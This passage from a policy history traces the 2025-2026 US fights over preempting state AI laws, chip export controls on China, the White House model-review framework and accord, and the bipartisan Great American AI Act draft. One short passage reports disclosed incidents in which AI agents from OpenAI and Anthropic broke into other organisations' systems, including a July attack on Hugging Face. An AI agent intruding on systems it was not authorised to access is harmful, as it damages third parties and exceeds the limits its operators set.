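The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment before dawn on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Even Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, and he was reportedly voting against every amendment.

The Senate had actually been much more closely divided. All 47 Democrats were expected to vote to delete the moratorium. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul brought the total to 50, but a tie would have left it in the bill. Susan Collins of Maine then became the 51st vote. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had also objected to the moratorium, so there may have been one or two votes to spare.

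Chilson says that Republican leaders then staged a united vote, aiming for 100 to 0. Blackburn's reversal had confused their party, and they needed to reunite it to pass the whole budget bill, which passed later that day by 51 to 50. Chilson had wanted the moratorium, so he had some reason to make its defeat look narrow. But the head count supports his account, and so does Cruz, who acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Dozens of the 99 senators had been ready to keep the moratorium a few hours earlier, so campaigners who later cited the vote as proof of a consensus were overstating their case.

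Transformer called the result a victory for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety, and guessed that a moratorium limited to bills like SB 1047 would have passed. Nobody can test that guess, but it is plausible because Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium when she believed it spared state laws protecting children and performers.

Schattschneider's account of conflict fits these weeks better than it fits the hearings of 2023. Supporters of the moratorium tried to keep the fight small by putting the measure in a large bill. Their opponents lost in the House committee and again on the House floor, then appealed to governors, churches and a talk-show audience. The companies had also made the dispute national by taking it from the states to Congress, and Schattschneider expected national disputes to draw in more people. His account explains less well why so many people joined. State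 attorneys general had their own laws to defend, and Megan Garcia, who wrote to lawmakers on behalf of bereaved parents, had been fighting Character.AI since 2024. They would probably have objected even if nobody had recruited them.

### Why blocking is easier than enacting

The moratorium's opponents did not have to agree on how to regulate AI, because defeating it would leave every state law in force. To pass a federal law together, they would have had to agree on what counts as AI, who enforces the rules, whether families can sue and whether states may go further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for instance, helped Hawley defeat the moratorium but later objected to his GUARD Act.

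Opponents could also object for any reason they liked. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* argued that people fighting a bad bill can fairly raise every objection to it, while people promoting a bill have to explain what it is really for. One reader drew the opposite lesson, that a sponsor should build a giant coalition by filling a bill with things other people want. But each addition may also create an opponent. R Street made this point about AI legislation in general, predicting that a bill covering copyright, children, elections and everything else would fail because it tried to cover too much.

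Blocking the moratorium also took fewer votes than passing a law would have. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and it usually fails if it lacks one of them. The moratorium was harder to stop than most bills because reconciliation removed the 60-vote requirement, and its opponents needed a majority to delete it. Even so, the 47 Senate Democrats needed only four Republicans to join them. To pass a law of their own, they would have needed 13, plus the support of the Republican House and Trump.

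In July 2025 more than 90 organisations, including some of the same groups, launched the People's AI Action Plan to counter the AI Action Plan that the White House was about to publish. The members listed by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, included the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East, Friends of the Earth, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the United Church of Christ's media ministry. The coalition called for good jobs, safe online spaces for children, clean and affordable energy, and an end to rules written by technology and oil lobbyists.

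This alliance was broader than most earlier ones on AI but much narrower than the one against the moratorium. The list did not include any prominent conservative organisations, Encode, or Americans for Responsible Innovation. Progressive groups organised the launch, so other groups may never have been asked to join. The plan was also closer to a statement of aims than a bill. It left the "concrete pathways" to the members' own work on different issues, so they did not have to settle their differences.

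### The defense bill

The White House plan, released on 23 July, proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI rules, but the administration did not act on the threat for several months. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders wanted to put a new moratorium in the defense bill. Congressional leaders often attach unrelated measures to that bill because it passes every year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) quoted Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, who saw no argument that the moratorium had anything to do with defense.

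Trump had earlier kept quiet, but on 18 November he called for one federal standard in place of 50 state systems. He warned that China would otherwise catch up and that some states were producing "Woke AI". He told Congress to put the standard in the defense bill or pass it separately.

By then the frontier-safety specialists among the opponents had a law of their own to defend. In September California had enacted SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. Thirty-six attorneys general sent Congress a letter on 25 November through the National Association of Attorneys General. They mentioned scams, chatbot outputs that feed delusions, and AI tools that engage children in "highly inappropriate" ways, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Bannon, Hawley and Paul again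 joined many Democrats in opposition, and the governors Gavin Newsom and Ron DeSantis were also opposed.

In early December Scalise gave up on using the defense bill to block state AI laws and said that Republican leaders would look for another bill. The version of the defense bill that Congress passed that month did not include the block.

Trump's silence in June may still have mattered, even though his support did not save the measure in December. In June a few loyal Republicans could have kept the moratorium alive, while the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democrats, who had little reason to follow Trump.

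### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It used several powers that he already had:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force that would do nothing except contest the states' AI laws.
- States with "onerous" AI laws became ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks.
- David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

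The funding condition resembled Cruz's, but it needed no vote in Congress. The order also directed Sacks and Kratsios not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, the issue over which Cruz's deal with Blackburn had broken down. The administration seems to have learned that the part of the coalition concerned with child safety was the most dangerous to it.

Trump probably turned to an executive order because Congress had refused to act, but he may not have waited for the second refusal. By 19 November, while Scalise was still promoting the defense bill, journalists had seen a draft of the order that included the task force and the funding penalty. The draft may have been a fallback or a way to put pressure on Congress.

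Supporters of preemption searched for a friendlier venue, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. They were losing in the states, so they went to Congress, and when they lost there they went to the White House. Bannon told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible had "deep roots" in the administration's technology office. Hawley and DeSantis criticized the White House's order, but the votes that had stopped Cruz in the Senate could not block it. Baumgartner and Jones also expect a new image of an issue to help move it to a new venue, but the framing hardly changed in this case. Supporters talked about China and a patchwork of state laws in all these venues.

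The new venue was easier to win in but had less power to block state laws. Congress had authorised the chip controls in advance, but no comparable law lets a president cancel state AI rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that preempting them generally takes an act of Congress. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued from the start that Trump lacked the authority to eliminate state laws. Even Chilson said in May 2026 that the power to preempt ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

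The order did not deter New York Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act later that December. Its effect in Colorado is less clear. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's 2024 law in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may have made the legislature act sooner, but companies had been pressing for changes since the 2024 law passed, and Polis had supported a pause on state AI laws before Trump issued his order.

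## 2025 and 2026: what happened to the security specialists

While the dispute over state laws brought new groups into AI policy, the security specialists were losing an argument about chip exports, the subject they had once controlled.

A few days before President Biden left office in January 2025, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls of October 2022 to most of the world. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, but most other countries faced limits on how many they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

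The withdrawal did not in itself favor China. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The administration's next decisions were about China.

### The argument over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China, but the Commerce Department blocked its sale there in April 2025. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and the company announced that the government had promised it licenses to sell the chip again. A month later Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

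Huang had an obvious commercial interest, and called China a $50 billion opportunity (Gordon, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, 2025). But he also argued on security grounds that restrictions mainly helped Chinese rivals such as Huawei, and that America was safer if China depended on American designs. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said more bluntly that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). He also described the H20 as part of a negotiation over Chinese rare earth minerals (Nextgov, *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*, 2025).

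Twenty security experts replied on 28 July in a letter to Lutnick, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They made four main arguments:

- The H20 is very good at inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. It does this better than the H100, which the government had banned from China, and the newest reasoning models depend heavily on inference.
- Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. Making them would use many of the parts and factories needed for the newer chips that American companies were waiting for.
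- China's army would end up using the chips, or the models that ran on them, whoever bought them first.
- Other governments might take the reversal as a sign that Washington would trade away its controls if pressed.

According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and a regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia's chips altogether. These decisions count against Huang's theory, because a government that expects to become dependent on a foreign chip can refuse to buy it. But they also weaken the letter's prediction that China would build its next generation of frontier models on H20s.

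In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department would decide on licenses case by case.

### Why they lost inside the government

The National Security Council staff had led the work on the 2022 chip controls. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, reorganised the council and cut back much of its work on technology.

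Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that anything "vaguely AI-related" came to him by default at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He estimated that the office had 25 or 30 people, compared with about 150 under Biden, and it had no budget or formal power of its own. Ball liked working there and thought it did more than its larger predecessor. But he said that the president's senior aides could usually force a cabinet secretary to compromise when they all agreed, and that this was much harder without the National Security Council. On export rules, he said, the general attitude was "that's Commerce's rule and we're going to let Commerce do it".

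Phenomenal World gives more weight to money. It describes an administration divided between security experts and a business camp, led by David Sacks, that saw export controls as lost earnings. When the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to propose that China should get leading American chips. By September, the head of AMD was conceding that the very best chips should stay under export controls, but talking mostly about the opportunity to sell American technology to the rest of the world.

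These explanations fit together. Nvidia already wanted to sell to China in 2022, but by 2025 it could make its case to a president and a commerce secretary who were open to it, with fewer expert staff to oppose it.

### Help from Congress

The specialists now turned to Congress, as the chip-equipment makers had in 2022, but with more success. In June 2025 Brookings organised a briefing for congressional staff. The panelists, who included two lawyers who had recently left the National Security Council staff and a fellow from CNAS, agreed that Congress should play an active part in controlling the spread of AI technology and give the Bureau of Industry and Security more resources.

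On the same day as the experts' letter, several senators sent their own, objecting that the administration was trading away security technology "without consultation or input from Congress", according to Senator Warner's office (2025). Two senior House Democrats made a similar complaint in *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

The security experts had also gained allies from other groups. Matt Pottinger, who worked in Trump's first White House, and Liza Tobin of CNAS signed the experts' letter. So did Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative group that criticizes free-market economics, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had just helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws.

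The security specialists' first attempt at a law failed. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Cloud companies were short of chips, so the bill had the kind of commercial beneficiary that the economist Bruce Yandle thought regulation needed. But Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and congressional leaders left it out of the 2025 defense bill. By then, populists were also attacking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Steve Bannon called him an "arms merchant", and the day after Huang visited Washington, six senators from both parties introduced another bill to stop the sales.

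By late 2026, the Senate's version of the next defense bill included three other bills. The final negotiators kept all three, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

| Bill | What it would do | Changes and objections |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over export decisions | The White House added provisions on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers |
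| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips after export, to stop smuggling | The chip industry called tracking costly and possibly unworkable; Nvidia then required it of some foreign customers |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, then extend American controls to their companies | Foreign companies may still service restricted machines in China if Washington permits it |

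A scandal involving Nvidia's Huang helped the security specialists. According to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*, news outlets reported in early November 2026 that he had had an affair with a Singapore technology company executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. He admitted to an affair but did not name the person, and Beijing called the spying claim unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

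The bills already had support before the scandal. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Senate's version already contained all three, and *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that a House committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January. But the House's defense bill had no comparable provisions, and Nvidia had won at the same stage a year before, so the scandal may well have decided what survived the final negotiations.

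This episode fits Culpepper's account of business power better than the 2022 controls did. Nvidia got its way in 2025 when few voters were thinking about chip licenses, and did badly once its chief executive made headlines. By the end of November, it was signaling it might accept limits on exports to America's adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described as a notable shift.

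The executive branch had also begun to tighten its controls. In November Commerce started requiring licenses for some shipments to foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Eastland, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed Commerce to do this, so the council had kept some of its influence. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling the H200 there.

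### Security returns through the models

In 2026 security concerns extended beyond chips to the models themselves. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find overlooked flaws in important software. The company gave it only to selected partners at first, so that they could strengthen their defenses before attackers had anything similar.

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, and with it the duty to report safety tests of very powerful models. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that partly revived the idea as a voluntary scheme. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government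 access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order prohibited agencies from making this a compulsory licensing system.

About a week later, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and the company took them down. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios thought the controls effectively created a licensing regime that could extend to other AI companies. If so, one department had used export law to create within days the kind of regime that the president's order had ruled out and the Senate's 2024 roadmap had not included. Ball, by then outside government, complained that officials had cut off foreign access to America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly".

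Axios also listed the people who were running AI policy that month:

- Lutnick, and under him Chris Fall, who heads the renamed AI Safety Institute
- Bessent
- Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff
- Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council
- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was quarreling with Bessent over how much the Treasury should be involved.

Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. The group was about as small as the one behind the 2022 chip controls, but it consisted mostly of cabinet members and political aides. The earlier group had been largely researchers who had written about chips for years. Nobody on the list worked for the National Security Council.

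The administration finished its review framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that uninvited companies would find it hard to decide whether to take part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

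There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the framework secret. A developer who knows the exact tests can train a model to pass them, and attackers could use the tests to learn which weaknesses worry the government. There seems to be less reason to keep companies from knowing which models the framework covers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favored the large companies that had seen the rules over open-source developers, most of whom had not.

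Secrecy also became harder to defend over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including the July attack on Hugging Face.

### New groups make security arguments

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, organised the letter. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Free Press on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The last two had defended preemption in 2025, while Americans for Responsible Innovation fought it.

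The organizations could agree because they were asking only to see the rules, so none of them had to say whether testing should be compulsory or how strict it should be. Their reasons were also broader than security. Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* lists cybersecurity and national security alongside jobs and children's wellbeing, and describes the framework as the only federal check on models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework.

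State officials used security arguments more directly. In November 2025, attorneys general wrote to Congress against preemption and talked about scams, delusions and children. On 24 September 2026, the attorneys general of 23 states, nearly all of them Democrats, warned that AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported that they cited the Hugging Face incident and asked for federal oversight of safety tests and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. The summer's news had made the security argument easy to explain, so they added it to the consumer-protection powers they already had, without needing a new venue or new allies.

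Earlier, in July, employees of AI companies had published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They had a kind of authority that the attorneys general and think tanks lacked, because they worked for the companies building the models.

Some of the old specialists joined these wider alliances. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies under the influence of foreign adversaries. Gizmodo reported that the signers of a protest letter included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the country's two large teachers' unions. Diana Banks Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had signed the H20 letter, also signed this one.

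### The White House accord

Trump responded to the summer's incidents by making an agreement with six companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so named because Trump had decided that the government should stop saying "artificial intelligence". Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee these measures.

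The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that it does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The group of signatories was small even within the industry. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

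Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Two of its four leaders hold security posts. Jay Clayton, who is in charge, is the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel and a former partner in Andreessen's investment firm. At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

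Security was therefore back at the center of White House policy, but officials with other careers had taken over the subject from the original specialists. The specialists had more success in Congress, where they were now part of a larger alliance and their long-standing aim of stricter chip controls was close to becoming law.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump promised the task force would also consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations. The task force may still do so, as it has until early February 2027 to report. But its members' 3 December meeting to set dates for carrying out the accord was with the six companies that had signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

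Nvidia was one of the companies at that meeting. On the same day, senators questioned Huang on national television about chips that had reached China, and Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the three chip bills into the final defense bill. Any of the 535 members of Congress can introduce a bill, and a sponsor needs many others' votes to pass it, so a group with a new concern has many offices to try. The president, however, can act on AI with a few advisers and chooses whom to invite. Participation can therefore widen in Congress while staying narrow in the White House.

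## 2026: left and right groups write joint demands

Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws defeated it twice in 2025 without agreeing on what Congress should pass instead, and supporters of preemption had never settled which national rules would replace the state ones. In 2026 both sides put more of their demands in writing.

### The January letter for preemption

On 28 January, 43 organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to set aside "certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence" for a limited time. Independent Women, a conservative group whose economics director signed the letter, published it. The first signature was from Americans for Prosperity, which the brothers Charles and David Koch founded.

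The signers argued that a few states were in effect setting national policy, and that this weakened democratic accountability. They have a point, since a voter in Ohio cannot remove a legislator in California. They also repeated the argument that startups cannot afford to comply with many different laws, and added that companies pass the cost on to customers.

Their request was milder than the ten-year moratorium of 2025. They wanted existing general laws to stay in force and federal agencies to keep working, and they presented preemption as a way to give Congress time to write a national framework. But they did not say which state laws should be preempted or for how long. They also asked Congress to displace state rules before writing its own, the sequence that had worried opponents of the moratorium.

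Most of the signers were free-market groups, including 11 state think tanks such as the Goldwater Institute in Arizona. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had both argued for the 2025 moratorium, signed for the Abundance Institute and R Street. Trade associations also signed, among them NetChoice, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. This fits Yandle's theory fairly well, because startups supply the sympathetic argument while some of the world's largest companies would also save money.

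### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On the day of that letter, a very different group was finishing a three-day meeting that the Future of Life Institute had organised in New Orleans. The nonprofit has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, and much of its money has come from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

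The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out on 4 March. It has 33 principles, although Dawn reported 34, under five headings:

- **Keeping humans in charge.** Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Powerful systems need an off switch.
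- **Avoiding concentration of power.** AI companies should get no bailouts or exemptions from oversight, and the public should share in the gains.
- **Protecting the human experience.** Companies should test chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts before releasing them, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.
- **Human agency and liberty.** AI systems should not become legal persons, and people should be able to correct or delete their data.
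- **Responsibility and accountability.** Developers should be liable for defects. Some executives should face criminal penalties, for instance if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

The individual endorsers included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Megan Garcia, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also endorsed it. The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed as organisations.

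These groups had now endorsed positive demands together, some of them drastic, but had not committed to much detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's printed version, signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. No principle mentions preemption, the AI question Congress was most likely to vote on.

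Some of the principles are also hard to combine in a law. The signers want AI to leave free speech alone, but they want mandatory labels and limits on what chatbots may say about themselves. A legislator would have to decide which principle matters more in a given case.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 83 percent of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone would say the opposite. On a harder question in the same survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). An organisation that campaigns for that policy commissioned the poll, and respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the wording probably affected the answers.

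The institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

### The White House framework

In a December 2025 order, President Trump told David Sacks and Michael Kratsios to recommend a federal law. They published their National Policy Framework on 20 March 2026. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) describes a four-page document with 27 recommendations in seven areas. The framework was not binding, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted, and it relied on existing agencies for oversight.

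The White House mainly asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The rest of the framework was more conciliatory. Sacks summed up the administration's priorities as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Child safety and creators were sensible additions because parents and performers had helped defeat the moratorium.

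For parents, the White House framework recommended privacy protections and age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Workers would get help with training in AI skills. Authors and artists got less, because the White House wanted courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal and told Congress not to interfere.

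Republicans had not agreed among themselves either. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn had released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. Alston & Bird found that it broadly followed the same priorities but differed on copyright and AI developers' liability. It would also have repealed Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

### Conservatives build their own organisations

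Days after the White House published its framework, a group of conservative organisations launched the Alliance for a Better Future. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the American Principles Project, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Janet Kelly, its chief executive, said the alliance would oppose companies seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections.

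The alliance describes itself as pro-innovation and wants "common-sense" guardrails, a phrase that could cover many different policies. It planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying, polling and advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* gave the budget but did not name the donors. The donors' identities matter because the group attacks the influence of wealthy companies, although undisclosed donors are common on all sides of the debate.

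Humans First is more populist. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, and helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. She became interested in AI after hearing about protests over data centers. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, relaying *Washington Post* reporting, her group planned rallies against data centers in five states. It also wanted stricter federal rules on models with hacking abilities. Kremer claimed Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing new models as a win, although he had weakened it before signing. Sacks called the group "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". The article does not say who funds the group.

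Humans First is a small test of Sabatier's prediction about alliances without shared beliefs. The organisers had planned a bipartisan coalition but split it into left and right wings after concluding that the two sides spoke different political languages and needed separate strategies. The split gives Sabatier some support, but the organisers said they did it for reasons of persuasion, not policy, and the wings might still ask Congress for the same law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman who works with Kremer's network, compared their coalition to the French resistance, which also united people who disagreed about most other things.

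### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law. Two more members from each party supported it. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium, arguing that Congress needed time to write national rules.

The strictest rules would apply to "large frontier developers", meaning builders of the most capable models with revenue above $500 million. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out what they would have to do:

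- publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- pay a licensed private auditor to check both whether they follow the plan and whether it is good enough.

Companies that broke the rules on plans and incident reports could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would take place twice a year.

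The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would license the auditors, and its authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. The provisions for workers are more limited. They would require employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor, and the Labor Department to study ways to help displaced workers. The summary does not include the unions' main demand, the right to bargain over AI.

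In return, Congress would preempt for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains how this would affect existing laws.

| State laws | What would happen to them |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all on frontier safety | Similar federal rules would take over, and state attorneys general could enforce them |
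| California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Congress would displace it; startups and open-source developers would no longer have this duty |
| Part of California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated media | Voluntary federal standards would replace it |
| Laws on how people deploy or use AI | They would stay in force |
| General laws on civil rights, labor, privacy and copyright, and product-liability suits | They would stay in force |

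The draft is therefore much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It is also the first of these preemption proposals to offer frontier-safety specialists something substantial in exchange, since California's SB 1047 tried and failed to require outside audits.

Yandle's argument is relevant to the auditors, who would gain customers required by law to hire them. They would also gain protection from one of the main consequences of doing the job badly, because people who suffer losses from an AI model could not sue the company that audited it.

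### The objections

According to Tech Times, a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said she would welcome serious regulation of dangerous AI but that preventing states from acting was "not acceptable". Carson also opposed preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups opposed the draft as well.

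On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the legislators complained that Congress would override state laws on the development of any AI model without putting a federal framework in their place. This is wrong about frontier safety, for which the draft has detailed rules. It is closer to right about training data and discrimination in the design of models, where a state could lose its own rule with no comparable federal rule to replace it.

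The 203 people named are less than 3 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and 28 are from Vermont. But they include some who know the subject particularly well, such as Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California.

Two days later Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns on technology and corporate power, sent congressional leaders a letter from more than 130 organisations. The group's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the Service Employees International Union, Common Cause and the Consumer Federation of America among the signatories.

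The signers' main argument, set out in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, was that companies could challenge state rules on deploying AI as rules on developing it. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon. The sponsors would presumably call this a rule on deployment, which the act would leave in place. But the signers pointed out that a company can only comply reliably by training the model to refuse, so it could tell a judge that the state was regulating development. They cited a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which critics had already objected would force companies to change how they train their models.

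The sponsors' reading of their own summary is better, because it limits preemption to laws "specifically targeting" development. The signers also weakened their case by including laws on self-driving cars and voice imitation that mostly concern use. But they were right that a company could benefit from a weak argument, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case she would probably win after years of litigation.

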